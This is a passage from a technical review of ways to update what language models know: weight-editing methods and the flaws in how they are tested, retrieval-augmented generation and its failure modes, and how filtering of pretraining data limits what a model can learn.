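- MEMIT, from the same group, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.
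- AlphaEdit allows only changes that have no effect on a sample of keys whose values it is meant to preserve.
- MEND trains a second network to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for a fact into a better-targeted weight change.
- GRACE leaves the original weights alone and keeps corrections in an added memory, which takes over when a question is close enough to a stored one.
- WISE also adds a memory for edits, with a router that chooses between it and the original weights.

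AlphaEdit's rule would prevent the leak in the example above, but it can be too strict. Nobody could edit (1, 0) while exactly preserving both (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), because those two keys cover every direction in the plane. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that AlphaEdit rules out some changes to a layer's output that make almost no difference to the model's performance.

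### Tests that supply the answer

Papers on editing methods soon reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits succeed as often when people ask the edited model ordinary questions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering collections. For each model, they took the questions it had got wrong and edited in the right answers one at a time, restoring the original weights before each edit.

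They tried six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, but could not run MEND on Llama-3-8b. Five of the methods are those already described, leaving out AlphaEdit. The sixth is FT-M, which fine-tunes a small part of the model on each fact. The table gives the results for Llama 2. Its final column shows a harder test, in which they made 1,000 edits to the same copy of the model.

| Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit | One edit, usual editing test | One edit, ordinary question answering | 1,000 edits in sequence, ordinary question answering |
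|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Average | 96.8% | 38.5% | 12.4% |

Across all three models, single edits averaged 95.6% on the usual test but 38.9% in ordinary question answering. Harder questions explain little of the drop, since it also appeared on the two older benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact, where edits averaged 43.8% and 55.7% in ordinary question answering.

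Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this procedure, in which the tester gives the model the question and the correct answer together, then checks which token the model would have predicted at each point in the answer. The usual scoring gives credit for each token that matches. For example, one question in QAEdit asks whom Grete Stern married. If the edited model gets "Horacio" wrong, teacher forcing still supplies "Horacio" before testing "Coppola", whereas in ordinary use the model has to continue from its own mistake.

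Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 write its own answers and kept the rest of the test the same. When the prompt included ordinary task instructions, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1% and WISE's from 83.8% to 59.2%.

Cutting the answer to the length of the target made an even bigger difference. If the right answer has four tokens, the usual test scores only the model's first four. When asked on what date April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model that answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" would pass, because only "April 1st" is scored. Without task instructions, letting the model finish its answer reduced ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8% and FT-M's from 100% to 20.2%. With instructions, which helped the models to stop, ROME's score still fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

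Some of these failures are arguably failures to stop generating text. Another edited model gave the first Nobel laureate in physics as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name several times. It seems to have learned the fact, so 38.5% may understate what the edits taught. The figure is still a fair measure of what a user would get, and an edit is not much of a correction if the model gives the right answer and then continues into a wrong one. Someone with only one fact to fix can at least try the edit on a copy of the model, ask a few questions in different words, and discard the copy if they don't like the answers.

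### After a thousand edits

Anyone who maintains a model will have more than one correction to make. In the sequential test, average success across the three models was about 9%, or about 3% without FT-M, which averaged 40.5%. ROME's success rate was 0.1% on every model.

The leaks in the two-dimensional example suggest one reason. Each edit slightly changes the values of overlapping keys, which may belong to earlier edits. Yang and colleagues saw this happen when they used MEMIT to add five batches of 20 facts to Llama 3. The first batch initially worked well, but later batches progressively undid it, and new edits also became less successful.

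The edits also damaged other knowledge. After 1,000 edits with FT-M, Llama 3 scored 0.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE left those answers unchanged but made only about 2% of the corrections. GRACE matches each question to a stored one by similarity, and adding task instructions was enough to cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even under teacher forcing. A high score for preserving other facts can therefore mean that the edits hardly took effect. *HiEdit* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a test with 8,000 edits, where other methods preserved neighbouring facts but had severe editing failures.

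### "Is" and "is not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that even successful edits teach a model something cruder than a fact. They edited models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not answer "English".

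One study tested nine methods of the ROME family, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets. Each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The study also tested negated statements, for example by training in the statement that a woman's mother language is *not* English and then asking what it is. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered with the edit's target ("English" in this example) after editing with MEMIT.

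| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked with "is" | Edited with "is", asked with "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |

Only the first column should be high. Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but that is too strong, because every method scored below 10% in the second column on Wiki-CounterFact with this model. Elsewhere, the edits do seem to have tied the name to the new word largely regardless of the sentence between them.

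ROME's design makes this unsurprising. It takes the key from the last token of the name, and a GPT-style model processes each token using only the text up to that point. At "Darrieux", the model hasn't yet reached "is" or "is not", so the store returns the same altered value in both cases. Only the later layers could distinguish the two sentences, and the edit doesn't train them to do so.

The second column is harder to interpret because the edits in this example are false, so "is not English" is true of the real Darrieux. Unedited models may also repeat their usual answer when a question contains "not", a tendency that *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) sets out to measure. Neither problem seems likely to explain the third column, where a model answers "English" just after being told "not English".

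In a second experiment, the model had to judge whether a statement of each edited fact was true or false. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and MEMIT, the model completed 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly. On ZsRE the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%, and on MQuAKE 69.9% and 14.9%. Guessing would get about half right, so in most of these tests the model still tended to reject the answer it had been edited to give. With another method, EMMET, the model got only 38.2% of the MQuAKE completions right but 74.1% of the judgements. Success at one task evidently does not guarantee success at the other. A later section covers whether an edit reaches other facts that depend on it.

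### How editors have responded

Researchers who work on editing have largely accepted the criticism of their tests. Ikram and colleagues agree that edits can appear to succeed while doing hidden damage to the model, and they also test models by having them write their own answers. The disagreement is about whether better editing methods can pass tests of this kind.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the Mirage study, argues that editing researchers had been using fine-tuning badly. They trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on without returning to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list several times. Switching to that approach alone raised the success rate of the fine-tuning method FT-M on 1,000 ZsRE facts from 75.3% to 99.7% with Llama 3.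 Training on several facts at once, instead of updating the weights after each one, also did less harm to the model's general abilities.

They then tried making the change at 160 locations in Llama 3 8B, from whole layers down to single matrices, to find the best one. Nearly all of them allowed almost perfect recall of the trained answers, which casts doubt on the idea that an editor must first find where a fact is stored. The location had more effect on how well the model answered rephrased questions and kept its other abilities.

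LocFT-BF fine-tunes one chosen matrix or layer on the whole list of edits. After 3,000 edits, three models writing their own answers were right 98.9% to 99.7% of the time across three datasets. With AlphaEdit, they were right 2.7% to 94.3% of the time on the same tests. After 100,000 edits with LocFT-BF, Qwen2.5-72B was right 99.8% of the time, but its average score on general benchmarks fell from 64.84% to 62.54%.

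These results are impressive, but the method gives up part of the original ambition, which was to make one small change and need no further work. When a new correction arrives, the holder adds it to the list and runs the fine-tuning again on the whole list. This is practical for 3,000 facts, which took about 15 minutes with Llama 3.

CrispEdit, a method from Ikram and colleagues, measures which directions in the weights matter for a sample of other tasks and changes the weights mainly in directions that don't. They report an average loss of less than 1% on general abilities. Making 3,000 edits takes six minutes on one GPU once the measurements are ready.

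Making edits strictly one at a time remains harder. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) presents GLIME, a method designed for this case. At each step, GLIME trains on the new fact and a few earlier ones so that the model doesn't lose them. It also trains on unrelated pairs of better and worse answers to keep the model's general behaviour steady, and it removes from each update the directions that earlier edits used. The table shows scores on MQuAKE after the full sequence of edits.

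| | Llama 3.1 8B, teacher forcing | Llama 3.1 8B, own answers | Llama 3.1 8B, own answers to rephrased questions | Qwen2.5-7B, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 4.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 31.0% | 3.5% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| WISE | 47.9% | 19.3% | 14.7% | 27.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% | 51.4% | 20.1% |
| GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 77.2% |

GLIME was less successful on ZsRE, with 67.0% for Llama and 41.7% for Qwen. Its scores for leaving Llama's answers to unrelated questions unchanged were only 37.9% on MQuAKE and 13.3% on ZsRE. Llama's general abilities held up better. For example, its score for following instructions fell from 53.2% to 48.6%. In a longer run of 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit deteriorated sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME stayed much more stable.

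Other work from 2026 tests larger numbers of edits. In *BetaEdit* (2026), several editors work after 300 edits but score zero on every measure after 5,000. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, find that some recent methods last because they share a step that rescales each update using running statistics from earlier ones. With this step, early edits can even help later ones; without it, the methods collapse immediately. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) extends to about 20,000 single edits and reports an average gain of 11.5 percentage points over the strongest competing methods. These results show that collapse isn't inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary use unless the models had to write and finish their own answers.

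LocFT-BF, CrispEdit and GLIME are not among the nine methods that failed the negation test. LocFT-BF may have an advantage there, since it trains on complete questions and doesn't tie the change to a key for the subject's name. But in the test with 100,000 edits, its score fell from 99.8% on the original questions to 57.6% on rephrased ones. Yang and colleagues note that the training data had only one question and answer for each fact, and suggest adding more varied examples, much as the advocates of further training do.

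## The case for leaving the weights alone and retrieving text

Training and editing both produce a new set of weights, and whoever holds them then has to find out what else has changed. People who favour retrieval would rather keep the correction in a document. If an employer raises its mileage rate, someone replaces a page of the handbook and the next answer can use the new figure. The page can carry a date, and the assistant can cite it so that a doubtful employee can look it up. If the page turns out to contain somebody's home address, the employer can delete it. When a model has been trained on the handbook instead, its weights don't record which page the rate came from, and they contain no separate page that the employer could delete.

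Even some researchers who want the knowledge in the weights accept most of this argument. The method that Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe in *RING* removes the need for an outside collection, but they acknowledge that a collection is easier to update and makes an answer's source easier to trace. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, calls retrieval the default for companies whose documents the model's developer never trained on. Retrieval can also supply facts that a model lacks entirely. For example, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues used biology text in the prompt.

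### From a handbook to an answer

A retrieval system prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical system, built at the University of California, Irvine. It first splits the documents into chunks of 1,000 tokens, each repeating the last 300 tokens of the one before, so a 50,000-token handbook becomes 71 chunks. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate a rate such as "38p a mile" from the heading that specifies which vehicles it covers.

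An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors in an index so that it can quickly find the ones closest to a given vector.

When an employee asks "What do I get for driving to a client?", the embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The system scores each chunk by multiplying its vector by the question's, number by number, and adding up the results. If each vector had only two numbers, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), the chunk on mileage (0.8, 0.6) and the chunk on holidays (1, 0). The mileage chunk would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the holiday chunk would score 0.6.

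This kind of search can find the right chunk even when the chunk shares almost no words with the question. It is less dependable for part numbers and unusual names, where a search for the exact words often works better. Many systems merge the results of both, and *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) reports that this has brought consistent gains.

The Irvine system uses only the vector search. It passes the 20 best chunks to a reranker, a model that processes the question and a chunk together. This estimates relevance more accurately than comparing two vectors made separately, but it would be too slow for a whole collection. The best four chunks go into the language model's prompt above the question, with an instruction to answer using only the supplied text.

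To correct such a system, the holder replaces the document and has the system split and embed the new version. The holder also has to remove the old chunks from the index, or the search may keep returning last year's rate.

### How often the answer will be right

Let *r* be the probability that the search finds the needed text, *a* the model's accuracy when it does, and *b* its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

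accuracy = *r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*b*

Suppose the search finds the right text 80% of the time, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time with that text and 20% of the time without it. Overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%.

Some questions need two passages, such as one with the mileage rate and another with the distance to the client's office. If the search finds each one independently, it finds both with probability 0.8² = 0.64. Accuracy drops to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 65%. This assumes that finding only one passage helps no more than finding neither. The search may also find both more often than this, because passages from the same document tend to turn up together.

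Better search helps most with the harder questions, which need two passages. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 12 points on those and 7 on questions that need only one.

### Comparisons with training

Later work usually starts from the comparison that Ovadia, Brief and colleagues made in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). They collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training cutoffs of three 7-billion-parameter models, and used GPT-4 to turn it into 910 multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues later ran a similar test on events of 2024, with more than 10,000 questions, each designed to require several facts. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, which both groups tested. Guessing would score 25%.

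| Mistral 7B | Events of 2023 | Events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Trained on the documents | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Trained on the documents with ten paraphrases of each chunk | 58.8% | – |
| Trained on questions and answers | – | 81.3% |
| Unchanged, with retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |

Retrieval easily beats training on the documents in both tests. Combining the two didn't help in the first test, where Mistral scored 81.0% with the combination. But the tests suited retrieval. Ovadia and colleagues point out that each question matched one chunk of the collection. Yang and colleagues also wrote every question from a single 200-token chunk, so even a question that needs several facts may need only one passage.

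Retrieval's accuracy also varied unpredictably with the number of text chunks retrieved. On anatomy questions, Mistral scored 61.5% with one chunk, 68.1% with two and 63.0% with three. Ovadia and colleagues found no number that worked best in general, and their published anatomy scores use only the best number for each model. Someone setting up a real system would have to choose the number in advance.

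The 81.3% in the second test can't be compared fairly with the retrieval score, because the model had practised on questions about the same event texts that the test questions came from. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions about every chunk, and Yang and colleagues trained the models on DeepSeek's questions and tested them on GPT-4's. Some practice questions may therefore have been very close to the ones in the test. The same problem affects the results for the other models, which also scored higher after training on questions than with retrieval. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 83.2% after training on questions and 67.2% with retrieval.

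The training also prepared the models for the test format. Yang and colleagues added a classification head, an extra layer that gives each option a score, and trained it on multiple-choice questions. The version with retrieval had only three worked examples in its prompt. On QASC, a test of school science, training on questions raised Mistral from about 35% to about 80%, even though its pretraining data probably covered much of the science. Part of the gain on the 2024 events could also come from learning the test format. A better experiment would have used different events for practice and testing, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their invented people.

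Neither study is a good guide to what training can do now. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 date from 2023, and neither group tried rewriting documents thousands of times. In the SQuAD test by Tang and colleagues, that method brought Qwen2.5-7B almost level with its open-book score. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) aims to do better than retrieval by training on a mixture of generated questions and documents.

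### A search inside the weights

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in August 2026. They collected about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025, totalling 342 million tokens, and translated them into English. They used GPT-5 to write 10,000 test questions.

The paper's own method, RING, duplicates a model's MLP layers. One copy keeps the original weights, the other stores the news, and a router chooses between them for each token. After training on the documents, the model learns to write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. It learns this first from examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewards it for matching the correct passage.

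The table gives results for the English questions. The time is how long the system took to produce its first token.

| | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, seconds | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.75% | 0.30 | 7.26% | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 21.37% | 0.34 | 22.70% | 0.65 |
| Training all weights | 26.92% | 0.39 | 28.78% | 0.60 |
| Retrieval, one document | 33.83% | 1.81 | 31.80% | 2.60 |
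| Retrieval, ten documents | 36.85% | 6.45 | 35.94% | 7.62 |
| Retrieval, ten reranked to three | 39.51% | 4.05 | 38.26% | 4.85 |
| RING | 35.08% | 0.40 | 41.19% | 0.78 |

Even the simplest retrieval system here beats ordinary training. RING does better than reranked retrieval only on the English questions with the larger model. On the Chinese questions, reranked retrieval leads by 8.69 points with the smaller model and 1.90 with the larger one. RING's training also included practice questions about other documents in the collection, an advantage ordinary retrieval doesn't have.

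RING's speed is harder to judge because it writes a passage of about 200 tokens before the answer. If the times in the table run to the first token of that passage, the user waits longer for the answer than the table shows. Ordinary retrieval does most of its extra work before the first token.

Even the best system in the comparison got more than half of the questions wrong, so a large collection of similar news stories is difficult for both approaches.

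RING also doesn't offer the control that people want from retrieval. Adding or removing documents takes more training, and Xu and colleagues warn that the passages the model writes from memory may paraphrase or distort what it learned. They suggest combining RING with outside checks where exact citation matters, and present RING as a method for fairly stable collections.

### Passages that the search misses

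When retrieval fails, the fault may be in the search, and the problem is partly geometric. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) uses known mathematical results to show that the number of dimensions in the embedding vectors limits which combinations of documents a search can return, whatever the question.

For example, suppose four documents have the vectors north (0, 1), east (1, 0), south (0, −1) and west (−1, 0). A question with the vector (*x*, *y*) gives them the scores *y*, *x*, −*y* and −*x*. A search that returns the two highest-scoring documents can return north and east, or any other neighbouring pair, but it can never return north and south, because when one scores above zero the other scores below zero, and either east or west scores at least zero. The system therefore can't answer a question that needs both north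 and south unless it returns more than two documents.

Real vectors are much longer and allow many more combinations, but the number of possible combinations also grows very quickly with the size of the collection. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a test of this weakness that uses simple questions, and leading embedding models failed it. Keyword search is less restricted because it effectively gives each word its own dimension.

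*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) introduced a test in which models answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The test has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, according to *CORE* (2026). Stronger search systems made the models' answers more accurate and reduced the number of searches they made.

### Passages that leave something out

A search can return text on the right subject that doesn't contain enough to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if the information in it, true or false, supports a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient if the question is which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

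Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, after finding that it correctly classified about 93% of 115 difficult examples. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine two to four facts, it labeled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, although the dataset supplies 20 passages for each question.

Leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which are easy to guess. For others, the passage contained part of the answer and the model already knew the rest. So *b* can be well above the 0.2 in the earlier example. With *b* at 0.35, the system in that example would score 79%, but an employer shouldn't expect *b* to be as high for facts found only in its handbook.

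Wrong answers are a bigger concern than the average score suggests. With retrieval, the share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Answering more often is reasonable when the retrieved passage contains the answer. But when the passage didn't contain enough information, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined, so a partly relevant passage can be worse than none for a user who would prefer no answer to a wrong one.

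To reduce these errors, Joren and colleagues combined the judgement of whether the retrieved text was sufficient with the model's estimate of its confidence. The system withheld the answers that seemed most likely to be wrong, which raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2–10%. Fine-tuning models to reply "I don't know" was less successful, because the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

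### Passages that contradict the weights

The text may also be wrong, and the model may quote it. But models often ignore a passage that contradicts what they learned in training, which protects users from some false passages and also makes true corrections less reliable. The 2026 review of language models therefore oversimplifies when it warns that a model will faithfully quote the wrong passage if a search returns it.

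*TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five open-weight models follow passages written to support a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and included three from the Qwen3 family. With ordinary retrieval, they gave that answer to 19–33% of easy science questions and 45–61% of medical ones. Without the passages, they gave it to at most 2.1% of the science questions and 15.2% of the medical ones.

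These figures probably understate how often a model would accept a real correction, because all the passages were false and the system compressed each one to 64 tokens, which may have removed useful detail. Most users would want a model to reject a false claim about basic science. With passages that supported the right answer, the same system raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about news from 49.1% to 96.3%.

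Whether a model follows the supplied text also depends on the fact. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models tend to rely on their weights for well-known facts and on the supplied text when they are less confident. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which contradictory text was least persuasive for facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the text's influence better than how well known the fact was. This is awkward for retrieval because facts that change, such as who the pope is, are the ones a holder most often needs to update.

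Yu and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is how models distribute attention. A model's attention to all the tokens in its prompt adds up to 1, so strong connections between the words of the question leave less attention for the passage. If the passage's scores add up to 2 and the question's add up to 8, the passage gets a fifth of the attention.

Yu and colleagues' method gives the passage a separate attention calculation and trains a small adapter to use the result, without changing the original weights. With Qwen3-14B, it raised the share of science answers that followed the false passage from 19.1% to 83.5%, but with Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions, that share fell from 45.4% to 27.6%. The attention explanation is incomplete at best. When they left out the second stage of training, which teaches the model to follow false passages, the share fell to almost zero despite the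 separate calculation.

A holder may not always want a model to follow retrieved text over its weights. An assistant that answers from a handbook checked by its owner should probably follow the handbook, even when the weights favour another answer, but one that searches the open web would be easier to mislead if it did the same. Control over the collection also matters when documents contradict one another, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats as a separate kind of conflict. If the index contains both last year's and this year's handbook, better attention to the retrieved text won't settle which rate is current. Dates can help, but removing the old handbook is simpler.

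### What search by agents has changed

The system described so far searches once, using the question as the employee wrote it. *T-Search* (2026) points out that this fails when the question doesn't name what the search has to find. If someone asks for the rate paid by "the company that bought our largest supplier", the system must first find out who the supplier is.

Search agents handle such questions in steps. The language model writes a query, processes the results and decides whether to search again. *Tessera* (2026) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a limit of eight searches per question. The model averaged between 2.1 and 2.8 searches.

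Extra searches raise *r* as long as they don't all miss the same passages. If a reworded second search finds half of the passages that the first one missed, *r* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and accuracy on the two-passage question rises from about 65% to 77%.

Tests mostly support this approach. In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026), splitting questions into parts and searching repeatedly improved ordinary retrieval on most of the datasets, but not on MuSiQue. *MC-Search* (2026), which uses questions about text and images, found that two fixed rounds of retrieval beat one but did worse than letting the model decide how to search. Some agents don't need an index; in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), they search the files directly with ordinary terminal tools.

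Agents also introduce new errors. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) compares how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 respond on BrowseComp-Plus when a likely candidate turns out to be wrong. In the cases where GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to drop the candidate and return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept searching for the candidate. In this way, knowledge in the weights can misdirect a search even when the right documents are available.

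Small models may have trouble with long searches. In *CAFE* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered only 4.4% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, and 7.7% after special training. That model is now old and the questions are unusually hard, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a small model would search a handbook. Still, a holder who replaces a single search with an agent needs a model that can plan the search, and the answers will be slower and more expensive.

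### How far retrieval can replace pretraining

A model that can look facts up may need to learn fewer of them. Singh, Yu and colleagues tested this in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave the models collections of text to search, varying the size of the collections, and tested the models on nine sets of questions. In the main experiment, the collections contained text that the models had not seen in training.

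They describe the results with this formula:

*L* = *P*(*N*, *D*) − *C* · (*N*/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((*D*/*N*)/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η*R*/10⁹)

*L* is the loss on the correct answer, so lower is better. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of pretraining tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the search collection. *P* is the loss without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the improvement from retrieval. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each set of questions. A positive δ means smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means models with less pretraining per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine sets.

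For Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, δ is 0.604. A model with a tenth of the parameters would therefore gain about four times as much (10^0.604 ≈ 4), if *R* and the ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters stayed the same.

When the measure is accuracy instead of loss, the result reverses, and larger models with more pretraining gained more from retrieval on most of the multiple-choice tests. Suppose retrieval raises the probability that a small model gives to the right answer from 1% to 3%, while a wrong answer stays at 5%. The loss falls a lot, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. Accuracy matters more to someone who wants correct answers, and by that measure retrieval works best with a model that has already learned a good deal.

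The collection didn't have to be very large. In the median case, a collection with one token per parameter, or 1 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, gave 91% of the largest improvement in loss. These were general web collections, so the result doesn't mean that a company can leave out half of its handbook.

Singh and colleagues also had the larger models search text from their own pretraining data. This gave 72–92% of the improvement that new text gave. Retrieval can evidently help even with facts that were in a model's training data, which fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models often store facts they can't reliably recall. A fact's presence in the training data is therefore no reason for a holder to leave it out of the search collection.

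Singh and colleagues compared retrieval with further pretraining by calculating how many extra pretraining tokens would reduce loss as much as retrieval did. Once a model had about five pretraining tokens per parameter, each token in the retrieval collection could replace more than one token of further pretraining, partly because additional pretraining was yielding smaller gains by then. Retrieval can therefore be an efficient substitute for pretraining at that point and still improve the model only slightly.

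These results may not apply directly to the models people download. Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on up to 59 times as much text as the largest amount tested. Singh and colleagues also used only one, fairly simple search system. When they wrote queries with the answer in mind, retrieval improved on knowledge-heavy tasks but hardly changed on others. They suggest that on reasoning tasks, models are limited by how well they can use the text, which better search doesn't improve.

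## The case that the original training data set the limit

Training, editing and retrieval all start with a pretrained model, and some researchers think pretraining settles most of what the model will ever know. On their view, later training mostly draws out what the model has already learned. A few examples can teach it to answer a question about the dose of paracetamol, instead of continuing the text like a medicine leaflet, because the dose appeared in many of the documents it was pretrained on. But if the developer's filters discarded every page on a subject, later training has nothing to draw out.

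In experiments by Hou and colleagues, Qwen3-4B learned facts about subjects that were new to it, so the strictest form of the claim, that a model can't learn anything missing from its original data, is false. A more careful version is that adding knowledge later is inefficient and that the model uses it less well than what it learned in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* supports the point about inefficiency. It calls learning new knowledge from small collections after pretraining "highly data-inefficient", though it also proposes a remedy.

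### What developers leave out

No developer trains on everything it can collect. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes ELMOD, a small German-first model, gives unusually exact figures for one release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | Documents left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,301 million | – |
| Language | 19.2 million | 0.83% |
| Single lines | 16.0 million | 83.26% |
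| Whole documents | 3.73 million | 23.30% |
| Web addresses | 3.68 million | 98.86% |
| Profanity | 3.65 million | 99.09% |
| Duplicates | 1.87 million | 51.12% |

The language filter removed most of the discarded documents, as expected for a model meant mainly for German, but fewer than one in ten of the documents that passed it also passed the remaining filters. Document-level filters usually target pages made up of menus, keyword lists or filler, which teach a model little and use up computing time. Because these filters rely on rough rules or a classifier's score, they probably also discard some untidy pages with facts that no tidier page contains.

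Developers remove duplicates because training on them is wasteful. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed near-identical copies of web documents, such as pages that differ only in their headers or footers, and then looked for repeated passages within documents. They cite earlier work showing that removing duplicates lets a model learn more from each token, and that repeating a document more than a handful of times soon stops helping. Later, they deliberately repeat some high-quality documents. The loss of factual knowledge is probably smaller than the halving in the ELMOD table suggests, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that repeating the same wording did little to help a model answer questions.

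Other filters protect people and website owners. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the developers of the Swiss Apertus models remove personal information from the text and screen it for toxic language. They also follow robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers what they may collect. They apply it retroactively, so if an owner opts out this year, they also drop copies of the page from earlier years. *Apertus* (2025) reports that this removed more tokens in English than in the other languages. The amount of data lost depends heavily on the exact rule. On MINT-1T, a collection that includes images, leaving out sites that had opted out would remove about 2% of the data, but accepting only sites in an existing database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%.

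Losing 2% of the training data can still remove all the material on a small subject. If the only newspaper that covers a town council opts out, the council's decisions may disappear from the data.

Developers tend to be vaguer about hazardous subjects. Google's documentation for Gemma 4, for example, doesn't list the subjects its safety filters cover. A user who finds the model weak on pathogens can't tell whether Google filtered the subject out, the web had little on it, or post-training made the model cautious. O'Brien and colleagues do say which biology text they removed, but they built their models for research.

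### Who publishes the data

Olmo 3 and K2 Horizon have public training data. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, also comes with its data and code (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). The Apertus developers keep a public spreadsheet of their final decisions about which data to use.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) adds the research models Pythia and OpenSciRef to the well-documented group. It classes Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 as models with public weights but limited information about training. Gemma 4 belongs with these. So for several of the most widely used model families, outsiders cannot count how many training documents mention a fact. Researchers have to do the count in the training data of less popular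 models or find a substitute for it.

### How often a fact has to appear

The best-known evidence for the view comes from older models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

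The document count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of those documents contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about obscure things don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

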